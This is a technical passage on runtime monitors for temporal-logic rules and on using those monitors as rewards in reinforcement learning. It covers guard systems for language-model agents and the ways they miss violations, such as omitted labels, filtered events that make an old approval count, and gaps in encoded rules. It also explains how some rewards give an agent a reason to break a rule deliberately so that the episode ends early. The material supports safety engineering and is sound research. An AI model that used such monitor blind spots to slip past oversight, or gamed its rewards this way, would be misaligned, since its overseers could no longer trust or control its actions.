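Bauer and colleagues object to basing monitors on informative prefixes because the alarm may come late or not at all. They accept that these monitors are useful in many settings and may be the most efficient choice. Engineers could write only intentionally safe formulas, but Kupferman and Vardi give no automatic translation into that class, and translating by hand can be difficult. Bauer and colleagues see only one disadvantage in reporting every bad prefix, which is that the user may find it harder to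 understand what went wrong.

The objection matters more if such formulas are common. Kupferman and Vardi do not expect many, since accidentally and pathologically safe formulas contain some redundancy, but Kupferman and Lampert report that formulas beyond the earlier constructions do come up in practice. Hazard lists can produce accidentally safe formulas without any odd wording. For example, the two conflicting rules about the step after an alarm are each intentionally safe, but their conjunction is only accidentally safe. If they conflicted about the tenth step after the alarm, a monitor that waits for an informative prefix would report the violation ten steps late, or one second at 100 milliseconds per step.

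## What a monitor can say during a run

During a run, a monitor outputs "violated", "satisfied" or "undecided". The first two are final, while "undecided" means only that some continuations of the run satisfy the requirement and others don't. For many requirements, at least one of the three outputs can never occur.

### The three verdicts

A monitor for G p outputs undecided until the first step without p, when it switches permanently to violated. It can never output satisfied, because p may fail at the next step. A monitor for F p switches permanently from undecided to satisfied at the first step with p, and it can never output violated, because no finite run refutes F p. R1 behaves like G p and R6 like F p. The monitor for R2 can reach either verdict, depending on the run, while the monitor for R5 stays undecided forever because no finite run can satisfy or violate R5.

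A long record of compliance therefore doesn't change the verdict on R1. The monitor gives the same output for a robot that has obeyed the rule for ten years as for one switched on a second ago.

Bauer and colleagues object that outputting only true or false misleads the user, although it would be simpler and some older definitions for finite traces do it. For R2, a two-valued monitor could output true both before the scan, when a movement would break the rule, and after the scan, when nothing can.

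Leucker's *LTL semantics for Runtime Verification* bases the three-valued output on two principles. Impartiality forbids a final verdict while some infinite continuation would lead to a different one. Anticipation requires a final verdict as soon as every infinite continuation leads to the same one. A timeout for R5 breaks impartiality, because a stop could still come after the report. Formula progression with only propositional simplification is impartial but can break anticipation, as with the two conflicting docking rules.

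### Monitorable requirements

Once a monitor has output "violated" or "satisfied", the program can switch it off. The program can also switch off an undecided monitor if no finite continuation of the trace so far is a good or a bad prefix. Bauer and colleagues call such a finite trace an ugly prefix, and they call a requirement monitorable if it has no ugly prefix.

For R5, every finite trace is ugly, including the empty one. For other requirements, a trace becomes ugly only partway through a run. For example, X scan ∨ GF scan requires either a scan at step 1 or scans that recur forever. A scan at step 1 satisfies it. Without one, only GF scan remains, which no finite trace can settle, so the prefix is ugly from then on. This didn't happen with any of the published formulas that Bauer and colleagues tested. All were monitorable except the 43 whose monitors had a single undecided state.

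Every safety property is monitorable. Let u be any finite trace. If all its continuations satisfy the property, u is a good prefix. If some continuation violates the property, it has a bad prefix, which we can lengthen if necessary until it contains all of u. In both cases u is not ugly. Co-safety properties are also monitorable, by the same argument applied to their negations.

Monitoring can also suit properties that are not safety properties, though people often assume otherwise. Bauer and colleagues show this with the formula ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ G p, which is true if r comes and p or q holds at every step before it, or if p holds forever.

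- It is not a co-safety property. The trace {p} {p} {p} … satisfies it but has no good prefix, because a step with none of the three propositions could always follow.
- It is not a safety property. The trace {q} {q} {q} … violates it but has no bad prefix, because r could still come.
- It has no ugly prefix. While the monitor is undecided, a step with r would satisfy the formula and a step with none of the three would violate it.

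The ordinary hazard list R1 ∧ R5 is neither a safety nor a co-safety property, but it is monitorable because the robot can always violate it by moving with the door open. Its monitor detects every violation of R1 and never detects an unanswered alarm. Monitorability therefore guarantees that a verdict always remains possible, but not that the monitor will catch every violation.

If the monitor for a safety property never outputs "violated" on a run, the run satisfies the property. This guarantee fails for ((p ∨ q) U r) ∨ G p. The monitor stays undecided forever on both {p} {p} {p} … and {q} {q} {q} …, although only the first run satisfies the formula.

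Nobody can observe an infinite run in full, but a monitor can still give a useful guarantee about the part observed so far. As long as the monitor for R1 is undecided, the robot has not yet moved with the door open. An undecided output for R5, however, gives no information about whether the controller responds to its alarms.

### When the run ends

Real runs end, for instance when a session closes or a simulator reaches its step limit. LTL on finite traces (LTLf) treats the finished trace as complete, so every formula is either true or false on it. F φ is true if φ holds at some step of the trace, and G φ is true if φ holds at every step.

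Consider R5, G(alarm → F stop), on the run ∅ {alarm} ∅ {stop} ∅. The LTLf value depends on where the run ends:

| Last step of the run | R5 in LTLf | Three-valued verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | undecided |
| 1 (the alarm) | false | undecided |
| 2 | false | undecided |
| 3 (the stop) | true | undecided |
| 4 | true | undecided |

If a step limit ends the episode at step 1, the episode counts as a violation under LTLf, even though the controller would have issued a stop two steps later. Suppose an alarm goes off at 1% of steps and the controller always answers it exactly two steps later. About 2% of episodes then end with an unanswered alarm and count as violations, although the controller did nothing wrong.

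Deadlines can cause the same problem. If the episode ends at the alarm step, R4's deadline has not yet passed, but R4 is false because X stop is false at the last step of a finite trace. With the weak next, R4 is true. For R1 to R4, this weak reading gives false on exactly the bad prefixes, so it matches the monitor's verdict.

Whether an unmet requirement counts as a failure depends on why the run ended. If a customer-service session closes without a required confirmation, the requirement has failed because no confirmation can follow. But if a step limit interrupts a robot, the trace doesn't show what the controller would have done next.

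A four-valued verdict distinguishes these cases. It keeps the two permanent verdicts and splits undecided into "currently satisfied" and "currently violated", according to the LTLf value of the run so far. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, apply it to language-model agents, programs in which a language model decides which software tools to call. In their system, ContrAgent, a rule of R5's form stays pending while the session is open. Before the session ends, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any required response that is still missing. If the response is still missing when the session ends, the rule fails.

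Rules like R5 need this final check, but Xiao and colleagues prove that it is redundant for safety properties, provided the environment met its assumptions. A completed run fails a safety property if and only if the monitor reported a permanent violation at or before the last step.

### When the labels are wrong

All these guarantees are about the trace, which may not match what happened. Because a violation verdict is permanent, one false label can spoil a whole run. Suppose the labelling function wrongly reports "moving with the door open" with probability ε at each step, independently of the other steps. The probability that a clean run of T steps ends with a false violation of R1 is

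1 − (1 − ε)^T ≈ 1 − e^(−εT)

For ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the probability is about 0.63. At 100 milliseconds per step, 1,000 steps take less than two minutes. To reduce the probability to 1%, ε would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for those 1,000 steps, and about 1 in 29 million for an eight-hour shift of 288,000 steps.

Missed labels, by contrast, hide real violations. If the labelling function misses a tenth of the steps at which the robot moves with the door open, a violation that lasts one step goes undetected with probability 0.1. One that lasts three steps goes undetected with probability 0.001 if the misses are independent, but they are not independent when a broken door sensor causes the function to miss every step.

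For a monitor with memory, the damage can appear long after the error:

| Labelling error | R2, while waiting for a scan | R3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a scan that did not happen | Satisfied for good, so it hides any later violation | Cancels an owed scan and can hide the next violation |
| Misses a real scan | The next movement is a false violation | The next movement is a false violation if a scan was owed |
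| Reports a door opening that did not happen | No effect | A movement before the next scan is a false violation |
| Misses a real door opening | No effect | Can hide a movement made without a new scan |

Engineers can make R1 less sensitive by requiring the hazard to last for two consecutive steps. If h stands for move ∧ door, the rule becomes G ¬(h ∧ X h), which is still a safety property. If errors are independent, the probability of a false violation in 1,000 steps falls from 63% to about 0.1%. But the monitor then reports violations one step later and misses any that last a single step.

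Missing information in a monitor's observations can be as harmful as wrong information. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, Ferrando (2026) proves that a monitor can be exact only if any two runs with the same observations also have the same correct answer. Ferrando's framework, AgenticRV, connects several kinds of monitors to one language-model agent. In one test, the agent could send a report on an incident only after approval for that incident. When the observations omitted the incident's identifier, the monitor allowed a report on one incident after approval for a different one. When they omitted the events that recorded approvals, the monitor blocked both legitimate reports.

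Filtering can also make an old event look recent. Another of Ferrando's rules requires an approval within the last six observed steps. Events that the filter drops don't count toward the six, so an older approval can still satisfy the rule.

A second monitor with its own labels can catch some errors. In another of Ferrando's tests, a label wrongly marked a report as free of secrets. The temporal monitor relied on this label and missed the problem, but another monitor that read the report's text detected it. Across 34 decisions, six of them on unsafe requests, each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through. Together they blocked all six and no safe ones. These are Ferrando's own results on seven constructed scenarios, and they don't estimate how often such errors occur in practice.

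Labels are most reliable when a program can read them directly from a log, as with tool calls. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs with the most influential label set to its true value, the share of runs they detected rose only from 75.1% to 75.4%. They attribute the undetected quarter to gaps in the rules. Some hazards have no computable label, and better sensors don't help with those.

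### Monitors for language-model agents

Many rules for these agents restrict the order of tool calls, and each call is a step of the trace. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that must authenticate a customer before it opens an order. Their system, Agent-C, translates such rules into first-order logic, which can also compare the data in different calls, so a rule can require that the order belongs to the authenticated customer. One of Xiao and colleagues' rules allows a refund only after a policy check. They write it in LTLf as (¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund, which is R2 with new names. They also use counters, for example to allow at most two transfers.

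Translating a rule into a formula is still easy to get wrong. Another rule in the same list requires the agent, after reading untrusted content, to get a new confirmation before it sends anything. The printed formula again has R2's form, which leaves out the reading and doesn't restrict sending after the first confirmation. The rule needs R3's form, G(read → (¬send W confirm)).

Before each tool call, Agent-C adds the proposed call to the trace and uses a solver to check whether any continuation satisfies the rules. If none does, the call would complete a bad prefix, so Agent-C discards it and has the model generate another. Because the solver checks all the rules together, it can also find conflicts between them, but this requires a logical search for each call. ContrAgent progresses each rule separately, which takes a fraction of a millisecond per call but can detect a violation late. It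 looks for conflicts between rules before the run.

Permanent verdicts cause a problem when the monitor checks proposed calls. Suppose the rule is "never request an unapproved action", and the monitor blocks such a request. The action never happened but the request did, so the verdict stays violated. If the program blocks everything while the verdict is violated, the agent can do nothing more, even with approval. Ferrando avoids this by checking whether each new request meets its conditions and recording past violations separately. ContrAgent instead removes a rejected call from the monitored trace.

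All the measurements that follow are the developers' own. Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with written policies. Conformance to the policies rose from 77.4% to 100% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% with GPT-5. Agent-C's design nearly guarantees these perfect scores if people encode the policy correctly, because it rejects any call that the encoded policy rules out. More surprisingly, the share of tasks the agents completed without breaking the policy also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

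Xiao and colleagues compared ContrAgent with two common alternatives on SOPBench, which tests whether agents follow operating procedures in seven customer-service domains. Some tasks are permitted and others forbidden. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Rules written into the prompt | 64% | 94% |
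| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, prompting blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. An automaton is attractive mainly because its verdict doesn't depend on how well the agent's model follows instructions. But on recorded runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rules caught only 54.7% of 95 unsafe runs, so the 98% may not hold for other collections of runs. Two of the three authors also work for Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of that company's software.

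A single rule can largely determine the result of such measurements. On another customer-service benchmark, τ²-bench, Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain. When Xiao and colleagues also required that no attempt break a rule, the figure was 0% in every domain. Nearly all the successful runs had broken the same rule, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. With that rule excluded, the figures were 59%, 26% and 19% across the domains. The monitor's report should name the broken rule, because an operator who sees only "violated" can't tell a minor messaging error from a wrongful refund.

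### Warnings before the violation

To warn of a violation before it happens, a monitor needs information about how the monitored program behaves. Leucker describes a predictive semantics based only on the continuations that a model of the program allows. It can give a verdict before the trace alone would justify one, and it has a fourth output for runs that don't fit the model.

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that uses probabilities instead. The monitor maps each situation to one of a few abstract states and learns from recorded runs how often each state follows another. This gives a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. During a run, the monitor calculates the probability of staying safe from the current state and warns if that probability falls below a threshold θ.

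For a deadline, ProbGuard combines the chain with a countdown monitor like the one for R4. Suppose the controller issues a stop with probability 0.5 at each step after an alarm. The probability that it meets the deadline is 0.875 with three steps left, 0.75 with two, and 0.5 with one. A threshold of 0.8 therefore triggers a warning two steps before the violation would occur. But the controller still meets the deadline after three quarters of these warnings, even though the model is exactly right.

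This calculation covers a single alarm. If alarms keep coming forever and each has the same chance of going unanswered, the probability of never missing a deadline is zero, so a useful warning has to refer to a limited period.

A warning is not a verdict, since the run may still turn out well. Its value depends on how often it comes and how often it is wrong. Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard in a driving simulator, on driving software that doesn't use a language model. Two of their seven scenarios ended in a collision:

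| Threshold θ | Warning before collision, scenario 3 | Warning before collision, scenario 6 | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.34 s | 12.57 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.76 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 23.87 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

At θ = 0.7, ProbGuard raised an alarm on every safe run, so the 38.66 seconds of warning are not evidence that it can predict a collision. At θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms, and its warnings in the seven scenarios came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead, so only some would leave time to brake.

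ProbGuard also monitored a simulated household agent based on GPT-4o-mini. Without a monitor, 40.63% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 59.38% of tasks. When ProbGuard halted the agent at a threshold of θ = 0.9, 2.60% of runs were unsafe, but the agent completed 10.42% of tasks. When it instead added a warning to the agent's prompt at the same threshold, 14.07% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 47.74% of tasks.

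Wang and colleagues learned each chain from only 30 runs. They calculated that limiting the error to at most 0.1 with 95% confidence would take 185 to 1,016 runs for driving and 530 to about 100,000 for the household agent. Even that many runs would not correct a poor choice of abstract states. If the robot cell's abstract states did not record whether a scan is still required, the chain would assign the same risk to a movement that R3 allows and one that it forbids.

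## Turning the monitor into a reward

So far the monitors have checked agents whose behaviour was already fixed. Engineers can also use a monitor during training, by giving the agent a reward of −1 when the run enters the "violated" state. An agent that maximises this reward breaks the rule as rarely as it can, provided that the penalty is not discounted and no other reward competes with it, but practical learning systems often meet neither condition.

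### Running the monitor beside the environment

Write s for the environment's state, q for the monitor's state and δ for the monitor's transition table. Each step goes as follows:

1. The agent observes the pair (s, q) and chooses an action a.
2. The environment moves to a new state s′.
3. The labelling function returns σ = L(s, a, s′), and the monitor moves to q′ = δ(q, σ).
4. The agent receives −1 if q′ is "violated" and q was not, and 0 otherwise.

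The pairs (s, q) are the states of a new MDP, the product of the environment and the monitor. Under action a, the product moves from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the environment's probability of moving from s to s′ if q′ = δ(q, σ), and with probability 0 otherwise. A program can run the product without knowing these probabilities by taking one step in the simulator and then updating the monitor. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) call such a construction a step-wise sampling-based reduction.

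Papers differ on which state's label they use. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use the label of the state the agent leaves, while the abstract reward machines of Alur and colleagues use the label of the state it enters. These reward machines never read the starting state's label. If the door is open at the start, the machine won't register that the robot has to scan unless somebody sets the machine's initial state accordingly.

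If a learner stores its values in a table, the nine-state automaton for R1 to R4 makes the table nine times as large. A neural network can instead receive one extra input per monitor state, set to 1 for the current state and 0 for the rest. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, encode their automaton this way for a simulated car. Separate monitors for the robot cell's four rules would add 13 inputs.

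### What the raw state leaves out

As with R2, a reward that depends only on s, a and s′ can't enforce R3 if the environment's state doesn't record whether the robot still has to scan. The robot can be in the same position with the door shut after {scan} ∅ and after {door} ∅, but moving next violates R3 only in the second run.

Computing the reward from the monitor solves this problem, but the agent also has to observe the monitor's state. Suppose it doesn't, each run passes through this position once, and the robot has a scan pending there in one run out of ten. Moving on earns a task reward of 0.05, and violating R3 carries a penalty of 1. Moving then yields 0.05 − 0.1 × 1 = −0.05 on average, so the agent learns to stay still, even in the nine runs out of ten where it could move safely. If moving earns 0.2 instead, the agent learns to move every time and violates R3 in one run out of ten.

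A robot that observes the monitor's state can move when the state is "free" and scan before moving when it is "scan owed". Because its policy depends on that state, the robot still needs the monitor after training, when it no longer receives rewards.

### The expected return is minus the probability of violation

No transition leaves the "violated" state, and the agent pays only on entering it, so it pays at most once per run. Without discounting, the rewards of a run therefore add up to −1 if the monitor ever enters "violated" and to 0 if it never does. The average of a quantity that is −1 with probability p and 0 otherwise is −p, so

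E[sum of rewards] = −P(the monitor enters "violated")

Each monitor for R1 to R4 enters "violated" on exactly the runs that break its rule. The expected return is therefore minus the probability of violation, so a policy that maximizes expected return also minimizes the probability of violation.

For R6, the agent receives +1 on first entering "satisfied". By the same argument, its expected return is the probability that the robot ever docks. The two rewards give different results for other requirements:

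| Requirement | Expected return with −1 on entering "violated" | Expected return with +1 on entering "satisfied" |
|---|---|---|
| R1 to R4 | −P(violation) | at most P(satisfaction) |
| R6, F docked | 0 | P(satisfaction) |
| ¬move U scan | −P(violation of R2) | P(satisfaction) |
| R5, G(alarm → F stop) | 0 | 0 |

The reward in the first column penalizes the agent only for leaving the safety closure, so a robot that never moves and never scans gets a perfect score on ¬move U scan.

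A list of rules can have a separate monitor and penalty for each rule, or a single automaton that penalizes a run once, however many rules it breaks. With separate penalties of 1, the expected return is minus the average number of broken rules. If policy A breaks R1 and R3 together in 10% of runs and policy B breaks only R1 in 15% of runs, the average penalty is 0.2 for A and 0.15 for B, so the agent prefers B. With the single automaton, the average penalty for A falls to 0.1 while B's stays at 0.15, so the agent prefers A.

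A one-time penalty also means that a robot that has broken R1 loses no more reward by breaking it again. If the episode continues, the program can reset the monitor after each violation. The expected return is then minus the average number of violations.

### Reward machines

The monitor becomes a reward machine when every transition into "violated" gives −1 and all others give 0. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte et al., 2019) showed how to generate such machines automatically. The engineer writes a list of pairs (r : φ), each a number and a formula. A program translates every formula into a DFA, runs the DFAs side by side and, at each step, adds up the numbers whose DFAs are in an accepting state. The resulting machine has at most as many states as the product of the DFAs' state counts. The program accepts formulas from LTL's safety and co-safety fragments, formulas about the past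 and regular expressions.

This construction pays at every step at which a formula is true of the run so far. With the pair (−1 : F(move ∧ door)), the agent loses 1 at the violation and 1 at every later step. At γ = 0.95, that adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 20 in place of 1. Without discounting or a step limit, the return is minus infinity for every policy that might ever break the rule, so it can't tell a careful policy from a reckless one. A past formula that is true only at the first violation avoids the repetition:

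(−1 : move ∧ door ∧ ¬Y O(move ∧ door))

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) considers reward machines less expressive than LTL because they match regular expressions and cannot express requirements on infinite sequences. This limit does not affect LTL safety properties, since a DFA can recognise their bad prefixes. *RECREG* (2026) works with regular safety properties, which any DFA can define, and observes that simple reward machines can encode rewards for them. Some of these properties cannot be expressed in LTL. For example, no LTL formula expresses the rule that the robot stays still at every even-numbered step, but a three-state monitor can check it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) uses reward machines for driving rules, again adding the machine's state to the environment's.

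### Discounting favours late violations

A discounted penalty depends on when the violation happens as well as on how likely it is. Here are two policies at γ = 0.95:

| Policy | Chance of violation | Steps ahead | Expected discounted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 |
| B | 0.5 | 20 | 0.5 × 0.95^20 ≈ 0.18 |

The agent prefers B, although B breaks the rule two and a half times as often.

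Any γ above about 0.953 would rank these two policies correctly, but no single value works in every environment. Suppose one action breaks the rule at the next step with probability 0.01 and never afterwards. Another breaks it with probability 0.0001 at every step, so a violation is eventually certain. At γ = 0.95, the expected penalties are 0.0095 and about 0.0019, so the action that makes a violation certain has a penalty about five times smaller. A larger γ gives the same wrong ranking if the probability per step is small enough.

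Alur and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for reachability, which covers requirements like R6. In their example, one action reaches the goal immediately but may fail, while the other is certain to reach it but only after a long delay. For any discounted reward machine the engineer chooses, some transition probabilities make the wrong policy optimal. The proof holds even for rewards that depend on the entire history, and Alur and colleagues remark that it adapts easily to safety.

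Their remedy is to maximise the average reward per step over an infinite run. The machine gives a reward of 1 at every step until the violation and 0 from then on. A run that violates the rule has an average of 0, however late the violation comes, and any other run has an average of 1. The expected average therefore equals the probability of satisfying the rule.

In episodes with a step limit, engineers can leave the penalty undiscounted or choose γ close enough to 1. With at most 1,000 steps, γ = 0.9999 reduces the latest possible penalty by less than 10%. Without a step limit, removing the discount can prevent a learner from finding the right values. If the robot can wait in some state without any reward, the undiscounted equation for that state only requires its value to equal itself, so any number satisfies it. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates a value for each state and action,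 may then never lower its estimates if they all start at 1, as Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*.

### The size of the penalty

The robot also has work to do, so the penalty competes with a task reward. Suppose a faster route adds 10 to the task reward and 0.001 to the probability of violation. A penalty of λ deters the robot from taking that route only if λ > 10 / 0.001 = 10,000. In general, λ has to exceed the added reward divided by the added probability of violation, and the engineer usually doesn't know that probability before training.

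A very large penalty for violations can make the agent avoid the task. If every policy that does the task has a violation probability of at least 0.002, a penalty of 10,000 lowers the expected return by at least 20. If the task is worth 10, the agent does best to stand still. Rare, large penalties also make returns noisy. A penalty of 10,000 with probability 0.001 has a standard deviation of about 316, which can easily hide a difference of 10 between two routes.

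### Limiting the probability instead

The engineer can state the acceptable risk directly by maximising the task reward subject to P(violation) ≤ d. This is a constrained MDP, which has a cost function as well as a reward function. If the cost is 1 on first entering "violated" and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, the expected total cost is the probability of violation.

A common way to solve such problems is to turn the penalty into a variable, the Lagrange multiplier λ, and adjust it during training. Zhang and colleagues use a separate multiplier for each rule and update it by

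λ ← max(0, λ + α(estimated cost − d))

where α is a step size. The penalty rises while the cost is above its limit and falls while it is below. The engineer no longer has to guess λ, but the search can be slow. If the fast route has a violation probability of 0.002, the slow one 0.001 and the limit is 0.0015, then λ has to climb to 10,000. With α = 1 and an excess of 0.0005 per update, that takes 20 million updates.

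At λ = 10,000 the two routes are equally good. The best policy within the limit picks one of them with equal probability at the start of each run. It satisfies the constraint on average, but half of its runs take a route that exceeds the limit, which may not be what the engineer meant.

Zhang and colleagues discount the cost, so their limit doesn't apply to the probability of violation. If the limit on the discounted cost were 0.185, policy B above would pass with a 50% chance of violation, while policy A would fail with a 20% chance. *RECREG* similarly notes that earlier work reaches optimality under LTL constraints only with the right discount factors and multipliers.

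In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) find the automaton states from which no accepting state is reachable, which for a safety rule means "violated". For every other state, they read off the condition that keeps the run out of these violated states. For R3, the condition in "free" is that the robot does not move with the door open unless a scan completes. In "scan owed", the condition is that the robot does not move at all unless a scan completes. A safety score is positive while the current state's condition holds and negative when it fails. The agent learns to predict the lowest score in the rest of the run instead of adding up costs. It then chooses the most rewarding action among those whose predicted score is above a threshold, normally 0.

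This replaces a sum of future costs with the simpler question of whether the run ever becomes unsafe. However, the formal constraint is on the average of the lowest score, so a policy can satisfy it and still carry a large risk. If the lowest score is +1 in 60% of runs and −1 in 40%, the average is 0.2 and the policy passes.

*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) removes the trade-off by ranking the two objectives. The agent first maximises the probability of satisfying the specification, then maximises discounted reward among the policies that reach that maximum probability. No gain in reward could then justify the extra 0.001 of risk. But if standing still never breaks a rule and every movement has even a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking one, the agent has to stand still.

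### When a violation ends the episode

Many training programs stop the episode at the first violation, when the verdict becomes final. This can give the agent a reason to break the rule. Suppose the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step, to encourage speed, and −20 for a violation, and that 50 steps of work remain. Finishing the job gives a total reward of −50. Breaking the rule at the next step ends the episode with a total of −21, so the agent's total is 29 higher if it breaks the rule immediately than if it finishes the job.

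If the episode continues after the violation, the robot still has to do its 50 steps of work, so breaking the rule raises the total penalty from 50 to 70. If the run can't continue, for example because the robot is damaged, the program can add the penalties for the remaining steps when the run stops. A constraint on the probability of violation also helps, because the violation still counts even if the episode ends.

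Some programs penalize a violation only by ending the episode early. This can work if the agent earns a positive reward at each step, but the penalty shrinks as the episode goes on. If the reward is 1 per step, an agent that commits a violation loses 50 with 50 steps left but only 2 with two steps left. Manganaris and colleagues regard both early termination and negative reward shaping as brittle ways to enforce safety in complex domains.

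### Rewards for liveness

GF scan requires scans to recur forever, so no finite run can settle whether it holds, and the agent never reaches a step where it has earned or forfeited the reward. R5 has the same structure, because it holds exactly when its two-state machine is in the "no alarm open" state infinitely often.

If we instead give a reward of 1 for every scan, we encourage frequent scans, which the formula doesn't require. Hahn and colleagues compare two policies. One visits an accepting transition every ten steps without fail. The other either visits one at every step or never visits any, each with probability 0.5. The second has the higher average reward per step, 0.5 against 0.1, although it satisfies the requirement with probability 0.5 and the first does so with probability 1. Alur and colleagues proved that no reward machine over the propositions, with average rewards, selects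 the right policy for GF p in every environment, so changing the reward values doesn't solve the problem. Such machines do exist for safety and reachability.

Hahn and colleagues instead make each scan send the run to an extra final state with probability 1 − ζ, and reward the learner only for reaching that state. If scans recur forever, the run reaches it with probability 1. If they stop after n scans, the run reaches it with probability 1 − ζⁿ, an error that vanishes as ζ approaches 1. When ζ is above some threshold below 1, the best policy for this reward is also the best one for the requirement. But the threshold depends on the environment's transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know.

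At ζ = 0.99, the agent waits an average of 100 scans before it receives any reward. In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) identify these late rewards and the long episodes they require as the method's drawback. They propose a version that gives rewards earlier and amounts to a biased form of discounting.

Bozkurt and colleagues use two discount factors. Each accepting step pays 1 − γ_B and discounts the future by γ_B, while every other step pays nothing and discounts by γ. Both factors approach 1, but γ has to approach it much faster. With 1 − γ_B equal to the square root of 1 − γ, the returns are:

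| Scans in the run | γ = 0.9999, γ_B = 0.99 | γ = 0.999999, γ_B = 0.999 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| At every tenth step, from step 0 | 0.918 | 0.991 | 1 |
| At the first ten steps, then never | 0.096 | 0.010 | 0 |

In the limit, the expected return equals the probability of satisfying GF scan. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) stress in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that nobody can reach this limit, so a learner always works with an approximation of the requirement. The undiscounted rewards for R1 to R4 and R6 don't need this limit.

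Ranking the objectives creates another difficulty for liveness. Suppose the robot must scan infinitely often, but earns 1 at each step without a scan and nothing at a scan. It can always gain a little by postponing the next scan, so no policy is best, and the robot can only come arbitrarily close to the optimal value. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* shows this with an equivalent example.

Work on rewards for liveness requirements continues. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) treats liveness as an average-reward problem for tasks that never end. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) uses a constrained formulation but leaves the case of multiple constraints to future work.

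### Sparse rewards and shaping

A safety reward is nonzero at most once per run, and the agent receives a nonzero reward less often as its policy improves. If the robot breaks R3 in one run out of 1,000, the other 999 runs all have a return of 0, including those in which it almost moved without the required scan.

The reward machine also lets the agent learn more from each run. Camacho and colleagues build on an algorithm that keeps a separate table of values for each state of the machine and updates all of them after every step. Suppose the robot moves with the door shut while the machine is in "free". The program looks up what the same step would have done in the other states and finds a penalty of −1 in "scan owed". The agent learns that this movement is forbidden when it owes a scan, without breaking the rule. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues had already combined formula progression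 with this kind of learning in *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL* (2018).

Another approach is potential-based shaping, which moves part of the penalty to earlier steps. The engineer assigns each monitor state q a number Φ(q), called its potential, and adds γΦ(q′) − Φ(q) to the reward for every transition from q to q′. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this doesn't change which policies are optimal. With γ = 1, the intermediate potentials cancel over a run, leaving only the last minus the first. If both are 0, the total reward is unchanged.

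R4's countdown shows how this works. For the controller from the ProbGuard example, which issues a stop with probability 0.5 at each step, the chance of missing the deadline is 0.125, 0.25 or 0.5 with three, two or one steps left. We use minus these chances as potentials, and 0 for "no alarm open" and "violated":

| What happens (γ = 1) | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm goes off without a stop | 0 | −0.125 |
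| First step after it without a stop | 0 | −0.125 |
| Second step without a stop | 0 | −0.25 |
| Third step without a stop: deadline missed | −1 | −0.5 |

The total is still −1, but the agent now receives part of the penalty at each step of delay. If it issues a stop with two steps left, it receives +0.25, which cancels the penalty so far. An episode that ends during the countdown needs the same correction, because otherwise the agent is penalized for a violation that never happened.

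Camacho and colleagues compute potentials automatically by treating the reward machine as a small MDP in which the agent can choose the labels freely. This doesn't help with the penalties of R1 to R4, because such an agent can always avoid the violation and every state therefore has value 0.

In their own example, an agent has to deliver coffee without stepping on any decorations, and the method uses the negative of the computed values as potentials. At γ = 0.9, stepping on a decoration at the start then gives an immediate reward of +0.9, although it makes the task impossible. The optimal policy still avoids decorations, but early in training the agent is rewarded for breaking the rule. With the opposite sign, the same step would give −0.9. In their tests, shaping sped up learning in two grid worlds but not in the third environment, the only one where the agent used a neural network.

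Shaping on monitor states also can't help with R1. R1's monitor has only one state before the violation, so a robot about to move through an open door has the same potential as one parked in its dock. To give the agent an earlier signal, the potential would also have to depend on the environment's state, such as whether the door is open and how fast the robot can stop.

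## What learning from these rewards can guarantee

The monitor for R1 has two states and reports every violation at the step where it happens. If an agent loses reward at each report, the best policy for that reward is the one with the lowest probability of violation. But the agent has to find that policy from a limited number of trials, without knowing the environment's probabilities. For R1, no number of trials chosen in advance is enough for every environment.

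### Which requirements an agent can learn

Yang and colleagues judge learning algorithms by whether they are "probably approximately correct" (PAC). The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. The algorithm samples N transitions from the environment and returns a policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, that policy's chance of satisfying the requirement must be within ε of the best possible. N may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and it must not depend on the transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them.

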